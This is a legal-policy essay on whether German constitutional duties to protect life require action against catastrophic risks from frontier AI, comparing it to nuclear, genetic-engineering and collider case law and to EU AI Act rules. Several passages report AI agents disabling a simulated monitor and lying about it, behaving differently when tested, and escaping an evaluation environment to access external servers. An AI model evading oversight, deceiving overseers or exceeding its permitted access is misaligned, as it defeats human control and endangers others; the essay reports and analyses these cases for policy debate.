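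A system may develop such a tendency without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned to reach that location, not to collect the coin. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers or users intended. The mistake was harmless here, but a more capable system pursuing the wrong goal might deceive people or resist being switched off.

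Laboratory tests have produced early signs of this. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about what they had done. Critics can fairly object that the instruction invited the behaviour. But models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a good result may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

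The *International AI Safety Report* concluded that the AI systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities needed to cause a loss of human control. It also found that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, task length more than triples in a year, so a court in late 2026 could not assume that the conclusion about loss of control still held.

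### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 it emerged that AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had left their supposedly controlled environment and gained access to servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. According to Katanich's Euronews report, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and gained full access to one. Anthropic, Meta and other companies have reported similar incidents during testing.

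The incident matters to a court because it happened outside a laboratory. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, investigated it. In the panel's press release of 21 September 2026, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, its co-chair Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel warned that current training methods can lead agents to develop goals nobody gave them, break safety rules they know about and hide what they have done.

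The UN panel defines loss of control more broadly than the *International AI Safety Report*. Under the panel's definition, humans have lost control if they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The report requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly, and that definition was not met here because people halted the agents. A lawyer who quoted the panel's findings under the report's definition would overstate what happened. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

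Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel blamed the model for what was mainly a failure of corporate oversight. They fear that talk of uncontrollable AI presents companies' carelessness as a technical mystery and distracts from ordinary liability. The panel's own finding that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked gives their view some support. But the two explanations are compatible, since an agent that violates instructions is most dangerous when the company running it has been careless. The people harmed face the same risk whichever failure came first, so the dispute matters more for the choice of remedy than for whether the risk exists.

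On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity". He called for independent verification and agreed red lines. Türk has authority on human rights, but he presented no new evidence about the risk and said he shared the concerns of people inside the industry. His speech therefore shows that a senior international official shares the concern, but a court should not count it as another scientific opinion.

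*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September, went further than the panel's findings. Bengio said that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the three documents are less independent of one another than they may appear.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a first general assessment, its *Preliminary Report* (2026), in July. The report's mandate is to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quotes its finding that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". When the panel presented the report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, according to UN News (2026), "We can no longer say we did not know." Governments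 now know that the risk is under serious discussion. But nuclear reactors had no scientific guarantee of safety either, and a court can infer little from the absence of a guarantee about how likely a disaster is.

### What AI researchers expect

The best-known figures on the probability of a catastrophe come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. One question was how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered it. The median was 5 per cent, but a minority with much higher estimates raised the mean to 16.2 per cent.

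The question combines two outcomes that a court might want to separate, because people who permanently lost power over their own future might still be alive. Part of the 5 per cent may therefore concern freedom and self-government more than the right to life.

The surveyors defend their method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. They asked four differently worded questions about outcomes like extinction, and the median answer was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of the researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of consequences as serious as human extinction.

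The four questions drew similar answers, so the result does not depend on the wording of any one question. But all four put the idea of a catastrophe in the researchers' minds. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), an article on a minor website, reports a University College London survey that used open questions instead, in which only 3 per cent of AI researchers worried about such an outcome. This second-hand figure is weak evidence, but it does not contradict the 2023 results, because someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still mention fraud or unemployment when asked what worries them about AI.

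The choice of respondents matters at least as much as the wording. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience a similar question, and the average answer was about 50 per cent. People who come to such an event are probably more worried than most. AI researchers are a better group to ask, but building AI systems does not make someone an expert on how those systems might cause a catastrophe. In another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the experts least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned. They may be underestimating the danger because they do not know the arguments, or people who already fear a catastrophe may be more likely to study the subject.

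Well-known individuals disagree even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 per cent, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist. Hinton's is 10 to 20 per cent. The highest figure is almost 10,000 times the lowest, whereas the estimates of the two groups that studied the Kalkar breeder differed by a factor of about 1,000 for its worst accident. The individuals' estimates differ partly because some people mean extinction and others mean a permanent loss of power.

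### Why a survey answer is not an accident rate

The survey figures look as if one could compare them with the calculated risk of a reactor. If the chance of a catastrophe within 100 years is 5 per cent and stays the same every year, the annual probability is

1 − 0.95^(1/100) ≈ 0.0005,

or about five in 10,000. That is more than five times the frequency of core melts in the first German Risk Study.

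The arithmetic is correct, but the two numbers have different origins. The reactor analysts calculated theirs from the failure rates of individual components, so critics could replace a rate they disputed and recalculate the result. A researcher who answers "5 per cent" usually shows no such steps, so nobody can check which assumption produced the number. Averaging 1,000 answers does not solve this problem, because the respondents may all have read the same arguments and made the same mistake.

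Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar objection in a 2024 essay on the probability of extinction from AI. They argued that a reliable forecast needs either comparable past events or a well-tested theory, and that forecasters of AI extinction have neither. They concluded that governments should not base policy on estimates that are only subjective opinions. In *Forget the “killing machine”* (2026), a blog post from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, the legal scholar Matthias Kettemann and Frederik Efferenn likewise write that there is no scientific way to assess whether percentages like those *Der Spiegel* quoted in a cover story are valid.

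The contrast with reactors is only partial, because the calculation for the worst Kalkar accident also included a step that the analysts could estimate only by asking experts. A survey can also be useful evidence that many informed people take a danger seriously, even if it cannot establish how large the danger is. If nobody can justify an estimate of 5 per cent, the same objection applies to LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 per cent.

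Better calculations may be possible for some AI risks. For example, analysts could divide a biological attack into steps and estimate how much an AI model helps with each. Bengio and colleagues note, however, that detailed models of how a loss of control would unfold are still missing. The tests that would supply the data also have a problem that reactor engineers do not face, because some AI models produce different results when they recognise a test.

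### The case for gradual dangers

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can cause harm. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because companies and institutions needed time to adapt. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, arguing that people decide what a model can access, however intelligent it is, and can withhold control over anything critical. They prefer measures that make society more resilient to many kinds of harm over measures designed for one hypothetical catastrophe.

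This argument depends partly on how fast people adopt AI. The *International AI Safety Report* found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer, and at least 700 million people were using leading systems every week by the time it appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that asking a chatbot for advice is very different from letting it run a power station. The Hugging Face incident is harder to answer, because the agents obtained access nobody had decided to give them. But people stopped the agents, and the incident led to closer scrutiny, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a society to learn to handle a new technology.

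Kettemann and Efferenn see many creeping dangers in AI rather than one existential threat. Banks use algorithms to assess borrowers, employers to draw up shift rosters, and platforms to select the news people see. Systems trained on past decisions can repeat the prejudices in them, sometimes in ways that even the developers cannot explain. They argue that the image of a killing machine distracts from these problems and from the people responsible for them.

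A court would find this evidence easier to use, because such harms have already happened and people can document them. But it does not disprove the larger danger, since a technology that discriminates against borrowers today can still help someone cause a pandemic later. Kettemann and Efferenn also argue that machines have no intentions and do not simply act. That is a reasonable warning against attributing malice to software, but an agent does not need intentions to break into a server. They wrote in March, four months before the public learned of the Hugging Face incident.

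German scientists expressed similar doubts in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a short paper of September 2025 from an expert network run by acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences. The ethicist Jessica Heesen called superintelligence only a hypothetical concept and an interesting thought experiment. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn thought a superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity was unlikely. She saw the dangers in the power AI gives a few people and in a lack of predictability and control, which she described as a structural feature of the technology. Her second concern overlaps with the UN panel's, although she does not expect it to end in extinction.

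The computer scientist Kristian Kersting wrote in the same paper that AI systems do not think logically and fail in new situations. This now looks wrong, because in the British test the two models found ways into the network that its designers had not planted.

### What German authorities have said

In November 2023 the German government joined the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable AI models. The declaration is a political statement and gives no probability, but it is still useful evidence because the government could not easily claim afterwards that it was unaware of the danger.

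The government's 2018 AI strategy focused on "weak" AI, meaning systems that solve particular practical problems, and left aside machines with general human abilities. That was sensible given the technology of the time, but it means the strategy contains little about the risks now in dispute.

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), assessed in April 2024 how AI was changing the threat from hackers. Its president, Claudia Plattner, said the office did not expect significant breakthroughs in AI, particularly large language models, in the near future. The British results of December 2026 show how quickly such an assessment can become outdated, so a court would need a new one from the BSI.

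## Could frontier AI risk fall outside tolerated residual risk?

There is a serious argument that it could. The Kalkar ruling required citizens to bear the risk that remained after parliament had approved nuclear power and an authority had checked each plant against the latest science. Frontier AI has gone through no comparable procedure. This argument supports a duty to examine and reduce the risk much more strongly than it supports a ban.

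No German court appears to have ruled on the question. Legal scholars have applied the German law of technical risk to AI, but apparently no one has applied the Kalkar threshold to frontier models. The argument therefore has to rely on analogies with reactors, genetic engineering and the Geneva collider.

### Is the danger comprehensible?

Under the 2010 collider order, the state may ignore a hypothetical chain of events, but it must respond to a comprehensible possibility of catastrophe that scientists discuss or cannot completely exclude. Some feared AI disasters meet this test more clearly than others.

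A pandemic is the easiest case because, as with the reactor at Kalkar, both sides would agree that the source of the danger is deadly and argue only about how likely the harm is.

Loss of control is closer to the collider case, because a government lawyer could call it a model with several uncertain premises. But a complainant in an AI case would have more evidence than the collider complainant had. They could cite the *International AI Safety Report*, which sets out the necessary conditions for loss of control one by one, and the UN panel's findings on the Hugging Face incident. A court would struggle to dismiss these as isolated warnings. It could more easily object that researchers still lack detailed models of how a loss of control would unfold.

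German law has dealt with a similar gap before. *Biologische Sicherheit bei der Nutzung der Gentechnik* (Gloede, Bechmann and colleagues 1993), a study by the Bundestag's technology assessment office, describes a dispute among scientists about genetically modified organisms. Some held that the risk of such an organism was the sum of the risks of its parts. Others expected effects that could not be derived from the parts, but often struggled to specify what a safety test should look for. People who warn of unexpected abilities in AI models have the same difficulty. Parliament regulated genetic engineering in 1990 without waiting for the dispute to be settled, and the Constitutional Court later allowed it to assume a basic risk that nobody had proved. The state may therefore act on a danger whose mechanism is partly unknown, though neither decision obliged it to.

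### Can anyone practically exclude it?

Physicists defending the collider could cite the survival of old, dense stars as evidence that it was safe. Frontier AI has no comparable natural test, and developers' own tests are less reliable if a model detects that it is being tested. A court could hardly call a disaster practically excluded if several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.

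The government's best answer would be to distinguish existing models from future ones. It could cite the *International AI Safety Report*'s reassuring conclusion about loss of control in 2025 systems, and commission a similar assessment of each new generation. The Court made much the same distinction in Kalkar when it treated the SNR 300 as a prototype and left the large-scale use of breeder reactors for later.

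The comparison with a prototype only partly helps the state. The SNR 300 was a single plant under official supervision, and each further breeder would have needed its own licence. A company can offer a new frontier model to hundreds of millions of people as soon as it finishes its own tests. If the state wants to rely on the limits of existing models, somebody has to establish those limits before each release.

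### Does Germany take part or only permit?

Under the collider order, a state that takes part in creating a catastrophic risk may have to refrain from the activity. Germany helped fund and govern CERN, but private companies develop frontier AI, and most of them are abroad. A ministry that buys access to a chatbot contributes little to the danger. The duty to refrain would become relevant if the federal government paid to train a frontier model.

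The Mülheim-Kärlich order offers another way to connect the state with the risk, because the Court held that the state shares responsibility for a reactor once it grants a permit. Frontier AI needs no such permit, so the government could argue that it shares no responsibility. That would be a strange result, because the state could then reduce its responsibility by regulating less.

Murswiek's theory avoids this problem by requiring the state to justify any risk its law obliges people to tolerate. It could apply to a resident who fears the AI model in a nearby data centre, because the law forbids her to cut the power and a civil court would probably refuse an injunction without evidence of a specific danger. But the theory is hard to limit, since the law obliges people to tolerate nearly everything it does not forbid.

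The duty to protect does not depend on either theory. The collider order therefore suggests that the state must take suitable precautions against the risks of private AI development, and the stricter duty to refrain probably does not apply.

### The argument from missing licensing

The argument depends on the order of events in Kalkar. Parliament's decision, the strict statute and the authority's checks came first, and citizens had to bear only the risk that remained.

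In a statement for the Bundestag on nuclear power, Raetzke writes that society has to bear the residual risk as long as the legislature prescribes the Atomic Energy Act's very high standard of precaution. This suggests that without such a standard, the state cannot yet call the risk residual.

The Bundestag has made no decision on frontier AI comparable to its 1959 decision on nuclear power, and no German authority has to approve a model before people can use it. European law does impose duties on developers, but *Digitales Risiko* (Klaus 2025), a study of the EU's risk-based digital legislation, describes this legislation as a rejection of prior official approval. Klaus also sees contradictions in how the legislation treats high risks, given the state's duties to protect.

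The argument is strongest where it relies on Kalkar's reason for tolerating residual risk, which is that human knowledge is limited. That reason justifies asking people to bear risks that nobody could discover or prevent with reasonable effort. Suppose a developer could halve the chance that its model helps someone make a biological weapon by testing for three more months. Half of the risk is then avoidable, and if the law lets the developer skip those tests, the limits of human knowledge do not explain why the public should bear that half.

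The closest precedent comes from genetic engineering. West Germany introduced safety guidelines in 1978, but they bound only state institutions. In 1981 the government expressly decided against a statute. The chemical company Hoechst later began building a plant to make human insulin with genetically modified organisms. After a group of citizens sued, a court in Kassel ordered the company to stop construction immediately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*.

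The order of the Higher Administrative Court of Hesse of 6 November 1989 went further than any nuclear decision. As Gloede and colleagues explain, the court held that companies could build and operate genetic engineering plants only if a statute expressly allowed the use of the technology, and that the general law on industrial emissions was not enough. Parliament passed the Genetic Engineering Act six months later, partly in response.

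A court that followed the Kassel order could stop frontier AI in Germany until parliament expressly permitted it. The legal scholar Gerd Winter and his co-authors welcomed the order because it required society to decide together before anyone released a new technology. Critics objected that it reversed a liberal state's presumption of freedom, under which the government has to justify a prohibition and citizens do not have to justify using their rights. By 1993 other courts and legal scholars had declined to follow the order in its strict form.

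The critics had the better argument, because the order gives no clear way to tell which technologies need parliament's permission, and a rule covering all of them would make every inventor wait for a statute.

The argument about AI can be more modest. Developers would remain free to work without a permit, but if people at risk complained that the state had done too little, the government could not defend itself by calling the danger residual, because nobody had yet required the safeguards that would reduce it to that level. The complainants would still have to show that the state had breached its duty under the Court's usual test.

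### Does the nuclear standard come from the Constitution?

The government could reply that parliament chose the strict standard for reactors and is free to choose a weaker one for AI. The text of Kalkar supports this. The German Federal Constitutional Court derived the "principle of the best possible protection against dangers and risks" from the Atomic Energy Act and held that the Act satisfied the Constitution, but it did not say that a less demanding statute would have failed. In the mobile phone case, where no comparable statute applied, a chamber of the Court required the government to do little more than follow the research.

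The reply is logically correct. Raetzke's "as long as" gives a condition under which people must bear the residual risk, but it does not prove that they are free of that burden whenever the condition is not met.

However, some of the requirements in Kalkar come from the Constitution itself rather than the Act. It obliges all state organs to make every effort to recognise possible dangers early and counter them. A legal opinion on extending the operating lives of nuclear power stations, published by the Bavarian Environment Ministry, also cites Kalkar for a constitutional minimum, under which parliament may decide for or against nuclear power but must protect life and health under Article 2(2) if it decides in favour. In the collider case, a chamber required the practical exclusion of an apocalyptic disaster although no statute set that standard. The reply is therefore weaker for a catastrophe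 than for an ordinary health risk, although a chamber order is only modest authority for this.

Even then, the Constitution may require a result without requiring a licence. This is close to the position of the legal scholar Martin Eifert, who became a justice of the Court's First Senate in 2023. His lecture *Staatliche Verantwortung für KI-Infrastrukturen und Datensicherheit*, published in 2020, describes the spread of AI as an experiment that society is conducting on itself in real time, and that fundamental rights and legislators must keep controlled. But the Constitution promises only that people end up with enough protection. Parliament chooses the means, and its leeway grows when future developments are uncertain. Eifert advises restraint in deriving specific rules for AI directly from the Constitution.

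Eifert finds most of the necessary tools, such as reporting duties, audits, liability and licensing, in environmental and technology law. He refers to a proposal by the government's Data Ethics Commission to make requirements stricter the more harm a system could cause. Systems with little potential for harm would face no special rules, more dangerous ones would need approval, and the state would ban those with unacceptable risks.

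Eifert's emphasis on parliament's choice is convincing for most uses of AI. He was mainly concerned with opaque decisions, hidden discrimination and systems that pursue a goal with unusual consistency, and courts and authorities can often correct such harm afterwards. Liability is much less useful against a pandemic, because the damages would exceed any company's assets and could not undo the deaths. Monitoring after release may also come too late if a developer has published a model that anyone can copy. Some check before release is hard to avoid for harm on this scale, but parliament could entrust it to independent auditors instead of a licensing authority. Eifert also warns against believing that familiar tools will solve AI's problems merely because they are available.

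### An assumed risk of one in a thousand

Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, but this does not settle the legal question under German law. Marburger (1981) notes in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* that in exceptional cases even a remote possibility of harm can matter, if the possible damage is great enough. The earlier expected-deaths illustration shows how the scale of the harm affects the result.

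That illustration tolerated 0.01 expected deaths a year. Assume that frontier AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing all 83 million people in Germany. The expected loss is then

0.001 × 83,000,000 = 83,000 deaths a year,

which is 8.3 million times the limit. If the tolerated probability fell with the square of the number of deaths, the assumed risk would be about 70 billion times too high. Over 40 years, the chance of the disaster would be

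1 − 0.999^40 ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 per cent.

These results rest on an assumed figure of one in a thousand, so they do not show how dangerous frontier AI is. If the true figure were one in a trillion, the expected loss would be about 0.00008 deaths a year, and the risk would be well within the limit.

The calculation also cannot serve as a legal test. Even if a judge gave the estimate only a one-in-a-million chance of being right, the risk would still be about eight times the limit, and the collider complainant could have won with the same arithmetic. A court has to examine the reasons for a warning before calculating the risk if it is to keep the distinction between a comprehensible danger and a hypothetical one.

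Germany might be able to prevent only a small share of the 83,000 expected deaths a year, or none. A German safety rule that reduced the assumed risk by one per cent would avert 830 of them, but it might avert none if the most dangerous models came from countries where the rule had no influence. A duty to protect can require only measures that make a difference, so a complainant would need evidence of the danger and evidence that the measures would reduce it.

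The state therefore still has a duty to protect life when a possible catastrophe is uncertain, but the uncertainty makes it harder to prove that the Constitution demands one particular measure. A complainant would have a better chance asking for an assessment of the risk than for a moratorium.

### Deference without an assessment

German courts leave disputed science to the executive, and AI researchers disagree about the risks of frontier models. In the nuclear cases, though, an authority had already assessed the risk. According to the 2008 court letter reproduced by IPPNW, the Wyhl judgment concerned the licensing authority's work of identifying and evaluating risks under the Atomic Energy Act. If no German authority has to do this work for a frontier model, a court may have no assessment to defer to.

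A court could rule on an AI case without settling the science itself. It could hold that the government must obtain a proper assessment before calling the risk tolerable. When the court in Schleswig revoked the licence for the nuclear waste store at Brunsbüttel, it similarly objected that the authority had not properly investigated possible attacks. For AI, the federal cybersecurity agency could carry out the assessment, or another body that has access to the models and is independent of their developers.

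This answer is stronger against the government than against parliament. The Brunsbüttel court enforced duties that a statute had imposed on an authority. Parliament has wider latitude, and in Neubauer the Court declined to derive a separate duty to investigate from Article 20a. A complainant would have to rely on the duty to gather information in the collider order and on the stricter review in the 1993 abortion judgment. Neither is certain to apply to a legislature that has not acted.

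### Benefits, research and business

Hoechst wanted to make insulin for people with diabetes, so the Kassel order also affected patients' health. AI developers can similarly argue that if their models help researchers find new treatments, delay will cause deaths. The duty to protect life supports this argument, because in the 2016 case about compulsory treatment it required parliament to make medical help possible.

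An invented example shows what a legislator would have to weigh. Suppose a new model would save 10,000 lives a year in Germany and a safety review would delay it by six months. The delay would cost 5,000 lives. The review would be worth this cost if it lowered the probability of a national catastrophe by more than

5,000 ÷ 83,000,000 ≈ 0.00006,

or about 6 per cent of an annual risk of one in a thousand. If the annual risk were only one in a million, eliminating it completely would avert just 83 expected deaths in a year, and the review would do more harm than good.

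The benefits may therefore justify accepting a considerable risk. That decision depends on estimates and values that parliament is supposed to weigh in public. The possible benefits are a reason for parliament to make the decision, but they cannot by themselves show that the risk is already residual.

The Basic Law also protects developers' freedom of research under Article 5(3) and freedom of occupation under Article 12(1). An American company without a German subsidiary can hardly rely on the freedom of occupation, because Article 19(3) extends fundamental rights only to domestic legal persons, a category the Court has widened to include companies from other EU countries. German researchers and start-ups have a stronger position. Gloede and colleagues report that the legal scholars Wolfgang Graf Vitzthum and Tatjana Geddert-Steinacher began with these freedoms in their expert opinion on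 genetic engineering and proposed weighing them against the rights of people at risk.

The Genetic Engineering Act shows how parliament can do that. It originally divided work in closed facilities into four safety levels. At the lowest level, a research laboratory only had to notify the authorities three months before starting work, while a commercial facility needed a licence. At the three higher levels, both needed a licence. An AI statute could likewise leave small experiments free and require approval only for the most capable models. This requirement would restrict fundamental rights, so it would have to be proportionate. But the Court accepted substantial burdens on farmers without proof of a specific danger in its 2010 judgment on genetic engineering, so uncertainty alone would not make the restriction unconstitutional.

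Genetic engineers also tried to learn about a danger before accepting it. They studied modified organisms in closed systems as far as possible before small field trials, and used worst-case scenarios to decide what to test. This method partly suits AI, although the agents in the Hugging Face incident left an environment that was supposed to be closed.

### Developers abroad

The people at risk from frontier AI include everyone in Germany, so the doubt in the Ramstein case about whether the duty to protect covers people abroad, in that case victims in Yemen, does not arise. But Germany has limited power over the source of the danger. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and the Bundestag cannot license a training run in California. Germany could restrict the sale or use of a model on its own territory, but this would not stop someone elsewhere from using the model to make a pathogen.

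In Neubauer, the Court did not let the state excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions. That reasoning applies only partly to AI. One country's emission cuts help a little on their own, but strict German AI rules achieve little unless they change how foreign companies behave, because one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster. Access to the European market may give German rules that influence, since a company might find it cheaper to build one safe model than two versions.

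The other part of the Neubauer reasoning, that the state must seek international solutions to a danger it cannot control alone, applies more directly. A complainant would still struggle to prove that the state had done too little, because judges would rarely rule that a government had negotiated badly.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the human right to life gives every state a positive obligation to regulate AI because of the risk of human extinction, even though scientists do not agree on the probability. They interpret this right using the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. Under that principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing preventive measures if the delay might have irreversible consequences.

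The theory fits the problem well because it would bind the countries where the developers are based. It also resembles Kalkar, because Druzin and colleagues write that most experts who warn of extinction consider the risk unclear and therefore impossible to discount. They do not claim that extinction is likely.

Its main weakness is the principle's unsettled legal status. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute its exact content, and states have mostly applied it to the environment and harmful technologies. Under Article 25 of the Basic Law, the general rules of international law are part of German federal law and rank above ordinary statutes. A German court could therefore apply such a duty, but only after making the bold finding that states generally accept precaution as binding law and that it extends to AI. The duty would also leave open how much regulation is enough,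 so the court would still face most of the questions it already faces under Article 2(2).

### Does Article 20a reach AI?

Complainants have good reason to invoke Article 20a, because its special duty of care has a lower threshold than the usual one for the right to life. But the article protects animals and the natural foundations of life, such as air, water, soil, the climate and other species. It does not refer to dangerous technology in general.

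Whether Article 20a applies therefore depends on what the AI might do. It would clearly be relevant if a model helped someone release an organism that destroyed crops or wild animals. The article also covers the electricity and water that data centres consume, though this is an ordinary environmental question. But a virus that infected only humans could kill most of the population and leave forests and rivers unharmed, so Article 2(2) would be the natural basis for a complaint.

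Article 20a requires the state to protect nature out of responsibility towards future generations, but it does not separately guarantee that those generations will exist. This wording makes it difficult to argue that the article also requires the state to prevent human extinction. A broader reading is possible, because it would be odd to preserve the foundations of human life for people whose existence the state had not tried to secure, but no decision of the Court has adopted it.

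Parliament could remove the doubt by amending the Basic Law, which requires a two-thirds majority in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states. *Verankerung des Atomausstiegs im Grundgesetz* (Roßnagel 2016) examined five ways to write the end of nuclear power into the constitution, including changes to Article 20a and a new sentence in Article 2(2). Similar amendments could name AI. Lawyers considered such a change for nuclear power, which suggests that the current Article 20a does not by itself decide whether the state may permit a technology.

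Until then, a judge might find good arguments on both sides. *In Dubio Pro Futura* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Christoph Winter, suggests that when the law allows several equally acceptable answers, a court should choose the one most favourable to humanity's long-term interests. It mentions unaligned AI among the risks that this rule should help to avert.

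Bublitz and Winter model the rule on the criminal law principle that a court must acquit if the facts remain in doubt. It would apply only after every other legal rule had failed to produce an answer, so in their view nobody would lose a firm legal entitlement. A company might lose a case it could otherwise have won, but it had no right to win that case. They add that judges already have to choose in such situations, and that an open rule is better than letting their political views or the time of day influence the choice.

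The proposed rule is not part of German law, and it would decide fewer AI cases than its purpose suggests. If the Constitution leaves a choice to parliament, the complaint already fails under existing law. The rule could matter earlier, for example when a court decides whether the special duty of care also applies to threats to human life. Even then, the judge would need to know which answer serves the future better. Developers will say that faster medical progress does, and their opponents will say that survival comes first. Bublitz and Winter suggest that a council on catastrophic and existential risks could advise the courts on such questions. Judges can already consult the IPCC on climate change, but the corresponding bodies for AI are new and have not yet agreed on how likely the worst outcomes are.

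## Do existing AI rules already satisfy the duty?

Existing AI rules probably satisfy the duty under the Court's usual test for a breach. EU law requires the developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a dangerous model off the market. But developers first decide how much risk is acceptable, and no authority has to approve a model before its release. The state would find these rules much harder to defend under the 2010 collider order, which requires scientific grounds for practically excluding a catastrophe.

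If Article 2(2) of the Basic Law obliges the German state to protect people against frontier AI, a court would examine all the protection that people in Germany already have, most of which comes from the EU.

### The AI Act's duties for frontier models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies directly in every member state. Its scope clause also binds developers outside the EU if they place a model on the EU market, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

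The Act distinguishes AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, from general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which companies build into such systems. Frontier models are general-purpose models. The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security. The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

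Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, and protect the model adequately against cyberattacks. Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain.

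The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, deals with that question. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories must always examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

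For each risk, a signatory defines severity levels, usually by what a model can do, and explains at which level the risk becomes unacceptable, including a safety margin. If a model exceeds the limit, the signatory must add safeguards or restrict or withhold the model. Normally it must also let independent evaluators test the model, and it must send the AI Office a risk report around the time of release.

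The Code leaves developers to set the limit. Suppose one developer considers the risk unacceptable once a model can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, while another considers it unacceptable only once a model can help experts design a new one. If a model could do only the former, the first developer would consider it too dangerous and the second would accept it. Both could comply with the Code if they justified their criteria, although the AI Office could challenge either justification.

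Germany once wanted to rely on developers even more. Shortly before the final negotiations in December 2023, Germany, France and Italy proposed mandatory self-regulation through a code of conduct, as Schwartmann and Köhler describe in *GPAI-Modelle und das erste KI-Gesetz der Welt*. The European Parliament insisted on statutory duties and largely prevailed. The Code revives part of the German idea by letting companies set their own limits, but a binding statute now backs the Code.

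### What Article 9 means by residual risk

The AI Act uses the term "residual risk" in Article 9, which applies to high-risk AI systems. These include systems that help control the electricity or water supply, so the article is somewhat relevant to disasters, but it does not apply to a frontier model as such.

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them as far as "technically feasible" through design. It must then take measures against the risks it cannot eliminate. The residual risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, and the provider is the first to judge whether it is.

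In the AI Act, "residual risk" means the risk left after safeguards, whether or not it is acceptable. In the Kalkar ruling, the term also implied that citizens had to bear the risk. A company that has documented a "residual risk" under Article 9 has therefore not shown that the Basic Law requires anyone to tolerate it.

The two laws also treat missing technology differently. A reactor operator cannot get a licence if engineers do not yet know how to build a necessary safeguard. Under Article 9, how far a provider must reduce a risk depends partly on what is feasible, though the provider still may not sell a system whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

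### The rules as they stand in December 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has only had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, obtain access to it, require corrective measures and impose fines. It can also require a developer to withdraw a model. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

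The AI Office began to use these powers within weeks, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. He represents developers, so his remark that the requests were less simple than their title suggested is at least a sign that companies take them seriously.

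The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), though the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post. That was in July, before the Commission could enforce anything, so the complaint is better evidence of how little the authorities knew then than of how the new powers work.

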